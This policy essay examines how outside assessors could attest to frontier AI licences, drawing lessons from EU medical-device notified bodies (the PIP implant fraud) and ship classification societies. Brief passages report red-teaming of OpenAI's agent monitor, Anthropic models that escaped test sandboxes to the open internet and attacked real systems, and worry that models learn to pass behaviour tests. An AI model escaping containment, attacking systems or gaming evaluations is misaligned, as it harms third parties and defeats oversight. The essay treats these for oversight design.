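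An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to staff. In the invented licence application, an embedded evaluator might have known about the sixth model, which the consultant left out of the forecast, from being there when the developer tested it.

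In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier companies to do so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea the same month. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites posts by Altman and four other industry leaders. The published work at OpenAI so far is narrower than embedding. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

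Under the open letter's conditions, an evaluation organisation would keep full editorial control and disclose what kind of access it had. No developer could own or govern it, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. The signatories also want each company to admit several organisations and let them disagree in public, which would help a licensing body see where a conclusion depends on one team's judgement.

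On 15 October, Anthropic published some terms of its own in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Evaluators should be experts in testing frontier models and hold no shares in the company. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

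These terms are too new to have changed much of the published work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR five days after the announcement, but under an older agreement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could still veto or redact their review, though it did neither.

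How assessors should be paid is also unsettled. Anthropic is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law on frontier AI with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. Including embedded evaluators in the law would matter because a company that admits them voluntarily can also ask them to leave. For a licence, the law would also need to specify whether the evaluators may report to the regulator without the company's consent.

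### How many assessors there are

The sector is small, but better funded than when Brundage and colleagues described it in January 2026. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Spread evenly, their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, enough to pay for more than 600 assessments at the top of Brundage and colleagues' price range for AAL-1, their lowest assurance level.

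Experienced people are probably harder to find than money. METR's largest published assessment of a single company occupied fewer than three full-time staff. If ten developers each applied for a licence once a year and each application took as much work, only about five or six assessors working year-round would be needed. But METR was answering one narrow question. An application would also cover security, compute and governance, and the scheme would need separate people to prepare evidence and to repeat the checks.

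Assessments are also short. METR takes four to ten weeks to review a finished report, and its staff have spent about three weeks at a time testing a developer's internal monitoring. These periods suit a company that wants an opinion before or soon after a release, but a training run that lasts several months would need an assessor to return at each checkpoint.

Most of the known assessors are American or British. METR and SecureBio are based in the United States. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, and Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work at Anthropic, both started in London. Their clients are just as concentrated. METR lists fifteen model evaluations since March 2023. It carried out twelve in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It carried out the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies'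 involvement.

Testing a released model from outside is useful, but it reveals nothing about the next training run. As things stand, a Chinese developer seeking an international licence would have to open its files to a firm in California or London. Beijing would be unlikely to allow that, and Washington would be just as reluctant to allow a Chinese assessor into OpenAI. An international scheme would need competent assessors in more countries before it could require an attestation from every developer.

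### Assessors as a security risk

An assessor with an employee's access also becomes a target for thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes no one obtained sensitive information either time. It still called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

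METR had already limited what its own staff could know, using the six levels of confidentiality described in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, so fewer people can leak the secret. Embedded evaluators will know more secrets, though, and an organisation that works inside several rival developers could become a more attractive target than any one of them. A licensing body should therefore hold an assessor to the same security standard as the developers whose secrets it keeps.

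Assessors can also cause harm through the tests they build. Developers often test an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, in an environment meant to be isolated from real-world systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that four Anthropic models reached the open internet during such tests, and that some attacked real organisations' systems. The same outside partner built the evaluations involved in all four incidents. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. METR found no sign of similar attacks in an initial scan of its own evaluations. An accreditor would have to examine an assessor's test environments as well as its staff and methods, because one faulty supplier can affect several developers at once.

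### Whether the methods can keep up

One objection to relying on assessors is that models change faster than anyone can develop ways to assess them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, makes a version of this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

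She proposes publishing much more of the evidence, since the field cannot develop standards if it has to trust assessors' private judgement. That seems right as a way to improve the methods, but it conflicts directly with the November redactions. A compromise would be to share the evidence with assessors at competing organisations, who could criticise one another's reasoning without revealing the evidence to rival developers.

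METR also proposes assessing each company at regular intervals instead of waiting for each new model. This prevents assessments from going badly out of date, but it doesn't improve weak tests. The March reviewers recommended harder tests that could establish an upper limit on what a model can do, which they believed were still feasible for the models of the time. The 2025 reviewers asked Anthropic to predict its models' performance in advance, much as *Certified Safe* would require at checkpoints. A failed prediction at least shows that the developer and its assessor understand the model less well than they thought.

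Assessors still face time pressure. If a developer's models improve twice as fast as before, a set of tests that would once have stayed difficult for a year will stay difficult for about six months. An eleven-week assessment would take more than two-fifths of that time.

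## Notified bodies in European product law

In the European Union, a notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a government has authorised to check products such as lifts and pacemakers before they go on sale. Notified bodies have done this work for more than thirty years, and they have legal authority that AI assessors, with only a few years' experience, almost entirely lack. For most medical devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body's certificate takes the place of a licence, because no public authority approves the individual device.

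A body that wants this work applies to the authority of the member state where it is based. The authority examines the body's staff, finances and procedures, and designates it for particular kinds of device. The government then notifies the European Commission and the other member states (hence the name), and the Commission lists the body in a public database.

A manufacturer may hire any listed body whose designation covers its product. A pacemaker company in Portugal, for example, can choose one in the Netherlands. The manufacturer signs a contract with the body and pays its fees. The body audits the manufacturer's quality system, the procedures it uses to design, make and check its products. For the riskiest devices, the body also examines the design dossier, the technical file on the product itself. If the body issues a certificate, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the device and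 can sell it in every member state without a second assessment.

The EU relies more heavily on its assessors than the proposed AI licence would, because in most of the licence designs a public authority reads the assessor's attestation and can reject it. National authorities can still inspect device makers and remove dangerous products, but usually only after sales have begun.

### The PIP breast implants

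Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold breast implants around the world. It hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system and examine its design dossier, according to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*). TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP submitted the design of its silicone implant on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified it nineteen days later.

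The dossier specified an approved silicone gel from an outside supplier, NuSil. A criminal investigation later established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that PIP made this cheap gel itself to save money.

TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (TÜV Rheinland, 2023) that its role under the rules was to verify the manufacturer's procedures. It did not test the finished implants. It visited PIP thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010, but never unannounced. PIP hid the unapproved gel whenever the auditors came for their annual check.

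Most of the auditors came from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary. They recorded serious and recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, and at one point could not check the company's complaints database. The Cour de cassation upheld a finding that the auditors had played down these problems and had recommended keeping the certificate.

The auditors also had evidence of the fraud itself. They checked raw materials by looking at purchase orders, and from 2002 those orders covered too little approved gel for the number of implants PIP was making. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel. Anyone who had compared gel purchases with implant production would have seen that something was wrong.

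TÜV Rheinland argued that this comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much the relevant implants needed and allow for old stock. The company also argued that PIP's reported rupture rate had stayed in line with other makers' until late 2009. If that is right, an auditor checking the reported rupture rate would have seen no sign of the fraud for seven years.

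Public inspectors from France's health products agency visited PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and discovered that many implants contained the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. It had sold nearly a million defective implants, and Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at 400,000, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants had them removed, and by 2015 the health authorities had counted 7,500 with a rupture, inflammation or other problem. A court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

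An AI assessor could use the check that TÜV Rheinland missed. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example has 50,000 chips, which provide 18.25 million chip-days in a year. Its declared training run takes 145 days and uses 7.25 million of them. The assessor should ask how the other 11 million were used and compare the answer with a record the developer does not control, such as the electricity supplier's bills. This comparison might reveal an undeclared run, which a sample of declared jobs could not, but it would not reveal a run on chips rented elsewhere.

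### Who was liable

PIP was insolvent, so patients and distributors sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held it liable and awarded 1,700 women €3,400 each as an advance on compensation. TÜV Rheinland paid €5.8 million. In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence decided that the certifier had met its obligations, and the women had to pay the money back, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : le certificateur TÜV mis hors de cause*. German courts had also ruled for TÜV Rheinland in every case they had heard, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

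One of the German cases reached the EU's highest court. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

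In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 judgment. TÜV Rheinland's side had said that it checked PIP's raw-material records, and the judges reasoned that it should therefore have investigated further (Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) summarises the ruling).

Two appeal courts found against TÜV Rheinland in 2021. In February the court in Aix-en-Provence admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed an advance of €3,000 each, but rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not show that they had the certified model. *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), the court's press release, states that the discrepancy in gel purchases called for unannounced visits and that these would inevitably have exposed the fraud. In May the Paris court awarded advances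 of €3,000 to €6,000 but held the certifier liable only for a limited period (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021), which began in September 2006.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and rejected the 2006 starting date, because the gel purchases had been suspicious well before then. A companion ruling from the same day, *Arrêt n° 299* (2023), cites a finding that auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The judges sent the unresolved claims to the appeal court in Lyon. They ruled the same way in 2024, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

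TÜV Rheinland's lawyer objected that the courts were pursuing the company that checked the procedures when PIP had committed the deception. The criminal courts did find that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland, but a victim of fraud can also be negligent, and TÜV Rheinland had the purchase orders.

Women outside Europe could claim too. The French judges reasoned that the CE mark inspires confidence abroad, where it has no legal force, because it implies strict checks. Countries that never joined an AI licensing treaty might similarly treat a licensed model as safe, so an assessor's mistake could harm people whose governments had no say in choosing the assessor.

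The threat of being sued should make assessors more careful, but the courts took thirteen years from the discovery of the fraud to establish TÜV Rheinland's negligence definitively, and thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way even then. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, argues against strict liability for AI assessors, which would make them liable even if they had not been negligent. She prefers rules that apply before anything goes wrong, including accreditation and independence requirements modelled on those for notified bodies. That seems the right priority for frontier AI, where the damage could exceed any assessor's insurance. Liability for negligence would still be worth keeping, because it gave French patients a way to examine in court what the auditors had known.

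### Stricter designation and unannounced visits

After the scandal the EU kept its private assessors but made it harder to become one. Regulation 2017/745, which has applied to medical devices since May 2021, required every existing body to apply for designation again. The national authority still examines the application first. A joint assessment team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states, then reviews it and visits the body. Other governments and the Commission can object before the designation takes effect.

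Joint assessment deals with a weakness of the old system, in which a single government decided whether a body was competent to issue certificates that were valid in every country. An international AI licence would have the same weakness if each state could approve its own assessors and the others had to accept their work.

The regulation also now requires routine checks of the kind missed at PIP. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the materials a company bought match the number of devices it produced. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so a five-year rule would have required at least one unannounced visit during that time. An AI licence would need unannounced visits during the training run.

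These checks may soon become less frequent. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules on medical devices (European Commission, *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, 2025). Certificates now last at most five years, but most would have no expiry date under the proposal, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*. Notified bodies would audit less often and sometimes remotely, with restrictions on unannounced audits, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*.

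MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, defends the plan as better targeted. Notified bodies would concentrate on companies with a poor record or worrying reports from the market, and could still make unannounced visits where the risk justified them. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, replies in *Medizinprodukte* (July 2026) that many defects would be found only after someone became suspicious or a patient was hurt. Both groups have a financial interest, and the TÜV-Verband warns that the reform threatens notified bodies' finances.

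The PIP case supports the TÜV-Verband's position on this point. Visits that depend on suspicion happen only if auditors become suspicious, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors had good reason to be suspicious for years but did not act on it. If the certifier's figures are right, PIP's reported rupture rate would not have marked it as a risky company either. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, and the TÜV-Verband complained the same day that it would mean fewer independent checks.

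### The backlog

Stricter designation left fewer bodies to do more work, at least at first. There were 50 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), published by the notified bodies' association. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) counted 53 in its latest survey. These figures include bodies that assess laboratory tests as well as devices. Team-NB's members, who issue about four-fifths of all certificates, reported these running totals under the new device regulation:

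| Year | Applications received | Certificates issued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,661 | 180 | 1,481 |
| 2021 | 4,666 | 892 | 3,774 |
| 2022 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 7,176 |
| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 9,666 |
| 2024 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 11,252 |
| 2025 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 12,025 |

The difference overstates the queue because it includes applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies rejected, but the waits are still long. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports Commission data from August 2025 showing that 60 per cent of bodies take 13 to 18 months to assess both the quality system and a product, and another 29 per cent take 19 to 24 months.

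A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* explains that the EU extended the transition to the new rules several times because notified bodies could not keep up. Under the extension adopted in 2023, many devices with certificates from the old system can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Tougher standards for assessors therefore meant that, for years, patients continued to receive devices approved under the rules that had failed in the PIP case.

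A shortage of assessors is only part of the explanation. According to IPN, manufacturers hold the file for 58 per cent of the time an application takes, often presumably to supply missing information, and more assessors would not have shortened that part of the process. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that notified bodies employed fewer people in 2025 because they had less work, although thousands of applications were still unfinished.

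AI licensing would involve perhaps a dozen developers instead of thousands of manufacturers, so the number of applications should be manageable. But if assessors were scarce, a licensing body could not copy the EU's remedy of extending old certificates, which lets an existing pacemaker stay on the market while its maker waits for a new one. A new training run has no certificate to extend. The licensing body would have to delay the run or let it start without a proper assessment, and a developer with 50,000 idle chips would press hard to start. The rules should state in advance that a shortage of assessors does not justify waiving the attestation.

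### Do manufacturers shop for lenient bodies?

A manufacturer that can choose among some fifty bodies has an incentive to look for a lenient one, and a body that needs customers has an incentive to be lenient. The usual reply is that an assessor's reputation is worth more than any one client's fee. Langenbucher lists the ways concern for reputation can fail to keep an assessor strict: outsiders may never learn of a bad assessment, one client may provide much of the assessor's income, and individual staff may gain from leniency even when the firm loses.

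PIP is poor evidence of shopping for a lenient assessor, though it is often the first example people think of. The company stayed with TÜV Rheinland for more than twelve years, and the problem was familiarity. TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary had done business with PIP since 1997 and grew steadily closer to it. The subsidiary handled PIP's commercial relations with the German parent, including setting the certifier's fee. In the appeal it lost, TÜV Rheinland also disputed the weight the Paris court had given to a training course at PIP's premises. One of the subsidiary's auditors had attended, and PIP had received a 31 per cent discount as a result. Changing assessors from time to time would reduce this kind of closeness, but it would also give a developer more chances to find a lenient one.

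By February 2025 notified bodies had rejected 650 of 28,489 device applications, or 2.3 per cent (*Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*). The most common reasons were an incomplete application and a device outside the body's designation, which together accounted for 65 per cent of refusals in the Commission's later data. The low refusal rate does not show whether the bodies are lenient, because manufacturers may correct faults during an assessment that lasts more than a year. A better test would be to compare how often devices approved by different bodies later injure patients.

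Regulation 2017/745 makes it harder for manufacturers to shop for a lenient notified body. They may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and they must tell a new body about any earlier application that they withdrew or that another body refused. AI licences should have the same rules, so that a developer could not escape an adverse conclusion by changing assessors.

The temptation may grow as the backlog shrinks. While the queue is long, a notified body can lose a difficult client without much harm, but one that is already cutting staff has more reason to keep every client.

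### What the AI Act requires of notified bodies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the use of notified bodies to some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Companies assess most of the systems on the Act's high-risk list themselves, including software that screens job applicants. Notified bodies examine some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need their approval, such as many medical devices.

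Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that would compromise its independence. It needs permanent staff who understand the relevant types of AI and data. If it hires outside experts, it must know enough to judge their work. Under these rules, the consultant who left the sixth model out of the developer's forecast could not have later assessed that forecast.

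Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a foreign body to do a notified body's work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Article 31 requirements or an equivalent standard. A treaty on AI licences could use a similar clause so that each country would not need to build its own assessment industry. But the clause only works between governments willing to sign such an agreement, which would be hardest to reach between the United States and China.

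The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply in stages from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, largely because the technical standards were late. Postponement would give prospective assessors more time to prepare but leave them without the customers who would pay for the preparation. The medical device proposal could shrink the market further, because it would also change the AI Act's list of product laws. The TÜV-Verband warned in December 2026 that exempting medical devices from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

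### External evaluators for general-purpose models

These procedures do not apply to frontier models as such, because the AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter that does not require a certificate from a notified body. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The invented developer's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is fifty times that threshold, yet no notified body would have to approve the run or the finished model. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

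The main provisions for outside assessors are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security. After release, the developer should also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards, to look for dangers the first tests missed.

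The developer chooses the evaluators, and no public authority has to accredit them. The developer can do without them if the new model is similar to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. It can also do without them if it has searched early enough and still cannot find anyone qualified, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

The second exception is understandable while there are so few competent evaluators, but it would be dangerous in a licence. A developer could set terms that no good assessor would accept, report that it could not find one, and carry on. The licensing body should withhold the licence when an assessment is missing, as it would after a disclaimer.

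## Classification societies and the certification of ships

Shipping is a closer model than EU product law for an international AI licence, because private assessors issue the safety certificates that international treaties require. Most of these assessors are classification societies, organisations that write technical rules for ships and check whether ships meet them. Merchants and insurers in London founded the oldest, Lloyd's Register, in 1760 to learn which ships were worth insuring. Other large societies include DNV in Norway, RINA in Italy and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS).

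### From the drawings to the certificates

Suppose a company orders a new ferry. The shipyard sends the drawings to a classification society, whose engineers check them against its published rules on the hull, engines and wiring. Surveyors then inspect the steel, visit the yard during construction and attend the sea trials. If the ferry meets the rules, the society issues a class certificate. Surveyors return every year, and about every five years they examine the ship more thoroughly and measure how much steel has rusted away. If they find a problem, they can impose a "condition of class", a repair or check that the owner must complete by a set date.

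The ferry also needs statutory certificates, which confirm that it meets treaties such as the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, is responsible for these certificates. SOLAS lets a flag state hand the inspections to a "recognized organization", usually a classification society, which can then issue the certificates in the state's name. A ship must have its class certificate before it can get the statutory ones, and the same society often issues both, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020) explains.

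The owner chooses both the flag and the society, and pays the society's fee. The flag state authorises the society and decides how to interpret the treaty rules. A society can demand repairs, and if the owner does not make them, the society should withdraw the certificate and tell the flag state. The flag state remains responsible, because SOLAS obliges it to "fully guarantee" that inspections are complete and efficient, even if none of its own officials boards the ship.

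Societies also write many of the criteria, so those competing for customers have an incentive to keep their rules cheap to follow. The largest societies have reduced this incentive by adopting common rules for the hulls of tankers and bulk carriers. In an AI scheme, the same incentive is another reason for the licensing body to write the criteria.

### What the International Maritime Organization does

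The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency where governments negotiate shipping treaties. It does not inspect ships, issue certificates or choose the societies. Each flag state authorises its own societies and sends the IMO a list of them and the powers it has given them.

The IMO sets minimum requirements for the societies in its *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), most of which has been binding since January 2015. A society may not design, build, own or maintain a ship that it certifies, or depend substantially on one company for its revenue. Only its own full employees may carry out surveys, except for some radio checks. The society must audit each of its offices at least once every three years, and an outside body must certify its quality system. The revenue rule is easy to meet for a society that serves thousands of shipowners, but it would be harder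 for an AI assessor, which might have only two or three clients.

The code is weaker on supervision. A flag state must verify that its societies comply, but the part of the code on how to do so is only guidance. It recommends that flag states inspect some ships themselves, review survey reports and track how often ports detain the ships each society has certified. A government with many registered ships and few maritime experts can do much less.

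The IMO's other instrument is its Member State Audit Scheme, compulsory since 2016, which examines how well governments carry out their treaty duties, much as Trager and colleagues' proposed AI organisation would certify states. The IMO cannot punish a government that does badly. The audits have some commercial effect because European ports treat a ship as low-risk only if its flag state has a good detention record and has undergone an IMO audit. However, the ports require only that the audit took place, so a flag state with poor audit results could still meet this requirement.

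### Controls by the EU and the industry

The EU has added the central supervision that the IMO lacks. Under Regulation 391/2009, member states may authorise only societies that the European Commission recognises. Inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency visit shipyards, ships and the societies' offices. The Commission must reassess each society at least every two years, and can fine it up to 5 per cent of its turnover or withdraw its recognition. Britain has kept an amended version of these rules since leaving the EU, according to the UK government's *MSN 1672 Amendment 4*.

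The EU's system for recognising classification societies is probably the best model in shipping for accrediting AI assessors. The European Commission decides for all member states, so a society cannot look for the most lenient government. The Commission can also punish bad work with a fine, without putting thousands of ships out of service. But the model depends on the EU's power to make binding law for its members, and no worldwide body has that power over shipping or AI.

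The societies also police one another through the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). Its dozen or so members class more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. They must follow a common quality scheme, which independent certification bodies audit, and IACS can expel a member. The RO Code lists IACS's quality requirements among its sources. An association of competitors may hesitate to expose a member's mistakes, but its members share an interest in excluding any society whose poor work would discredit the rest.

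### Port inspections and the ranking of societies

Port state control makes all of these controls more credible. It allows a country to inspect a foreign ship that enters one of its ports and detain the ship until the owner repairs serious faults. The inspectors are independent of the owner, the flag state and the classification society, and their own country's coast is at risk if the certificates are wrong.

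Twenty-seven countries, all European except Canada, coordinate these inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), they carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, found faults during 60 per cent of them and detained ships 688 times. In about 100 of the detentions, inspectors held a classification society responsible for a serious fault.

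The Paris MoU uses three years of these society-related detentions to rank the societies. It allows a society detentions in 2 per cent of inspections, then asks whether the actual number is so far from 2 per cent that chance is an unlikely explanation. For *N* inspections, the limit for a "high" rating is:

0.02*N* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.02 × 0.98)

DNV's 18,350 inspections give a limit of 335 detentions. It had 26, so it rates "high". A similar formula, with the last two terms added instead of subtracted, sets the limit above which a society rates "low". The 2023–2025 ranking has 11 societies rated high, 18 rated medium and 3 entries rated low, one of which is a collective entry called "Other". These are some of the results:

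| Society | Inspections | Detentions linked to the society | Rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | High |
| China Classification Society | 1,360 | 4 | 0.29% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Russian Maritime Register of Shipping | 146 | 0 | 0% | High |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% | Medium |
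| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |

Classification societies from rival powers appear in the same ranking, which is encouraging for an international AI scheme. Port authorities in Rotterdam can accept a certificate from a Chinese society partly because Dutch inspectors can board the ship and check it themselves.

The ranking exposes the worst societies but does little to distinguish the rest. Its 2 per cent allowance is more than four times the 2025 average of 0.43 per cent. ABS could have had 100 detentions instead of 5 and still been rated high. In 2025, inspectors attributed 46 serious faults to RINA and 10 to DNV. RINA's rate per certificate examined was about ten times DNV's, yet both are rated high. The Paris MoU itself reports that the quality of certain societies has measurably declined without affecting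 the categories, and it plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

Small samples cause a different error. Intermaritime Certification Services rates high with no detentions in 78 inspections. A society whose true detention rate was 2 per cent would have a 21 per cent chance of the same record (0.98⁷⁸), so the rating may be partly due to luck. The ranking excludes societies with fewer than 60 inspections, but even 60 is too few to distinguish a good society from an average one.

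Inspectors also choose ships by risk instead of at random, so a society's rate partly reflects which ships the ports select. The ratings then influence that selection. IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* reports that the latest ratings have counted towards ships' risk profiles since 1 July 2026. Ships certified by a society with an undeservedly high rating may therefore receive fewer of the inspections that could correct that rating.

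Detention records miss some ships. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and of a rise in false flags and fraudulent certificates. A good detention record also doesn't guarantee that governments will accept a society. The Russian register rates high, but IACS withdrew its membership in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and an EU court upheld most of the EU's sanctions against it on 4 November 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Court Upholds Restrictive Measures Imposed on Russian Maritime Register* (2026). Accreditation of AI assessors could also break down over politics, even if the assessors did good work.

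### The Erika and the Prestige

Two oil spills led the EU to tighten its supervision of classification societies. The Erika, a tanker built in 1975 and registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. RINA, which had certified the ship, had surveyed it only weeks earlier. Corrosion had weakened the structure around its ballast tanks. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total of causing pollution through carelessness. The court fined RINA €375,000, and France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction in 2012.

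The Prestige, a tanker built in 1976 and registered in the Bahamas, began to fail in a storm off north-western Spain in November 2002. Spain refused it shelter and sent it out to sea, where it broke in two six days later. It spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had approved the ship after a major survey and steel repairs in China in 2001, and had surveyed it again in May 2002, but the side of the hull gave way near the ballast tanks.

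Spain sued ABS in New York. In 2010 a federal judge ruled that a classification society owed no duty to a coastal state in such a case. In 2012 an appeals court rejected Spain's claim on the narrower ground that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness. The court did not decide whether ABS had a duty to avoid reckless conduct.

The French courts convicted RINA of carelessness, whereas Spain had to prove that ABS was reckless, which is much harder, so the different outcomes do not show that ABS did better work. An AI assessor might similarly be liable for a careless attestation in Paris but not in New York. A treaty on AI licences should set the standard of liability, because a developer could otherwise hire an assessor in whichever country protects assessors best.

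### The Al Salam Boccaccio 98

Another RINA-certified ship, the ferry Al Salam Boccaccio 98, sank in the Red Sea in February 2006 on its way from Saudi Arabia to Egypt. More than 1,000 people died. The ferry flew Panama's flag, and its owner was a Panamanian company whose capital was entirely Egyptian, according to the Italian Supreme Court of Cassation's *Judgment (No 28180-20)* (2020). Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa, where it has its headquarters.

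RINA claimed immunity, arguing that it had certified the ferry on Panama's behalf and that one country's courts cannot judge another country's sovereign acts. The Genoa court asked how EU law applied, and the Court of Justice of the European Union answered in 2020 that acting for a state does not by itself make a company's work sovereign. RINA had worked under a commercial contract with the shipowner and had checked the ship against rules that others had laid down. The law, not RINA, barred the ferry from sailing without a certificate. Immunity therefore did not prevent the case from going ahead, subject to the Genoa court's own check of the facts.

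An AI assessor that signs attestations for a national authority could also claim the immunity of the government that authorised it. The European ruling would not bind courts in California or Beijing, so an AI treaty should state that assessors do not share that immunity.

The Genoa court filed its judgment on 17 September 2026 and held RINA liable for more than €60 million. inforMARE's *Naufragio dell'Al Salam Boccaccio '98, RINA responsabile secondo il tribunale di Genova* (2026) summarises the findings, which rest on a 687-page report by three court-appointed experts. Water used to fight a fire on the car deck collected there, and the ferry began to lean to the right. The captain filled ballast tanks on the left to bring it upright. On most ships, the air vents of these tanks open over the side, but on this ferry they opened onto the car deck, so the overflow flooded the deck and the ferry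 capsized.

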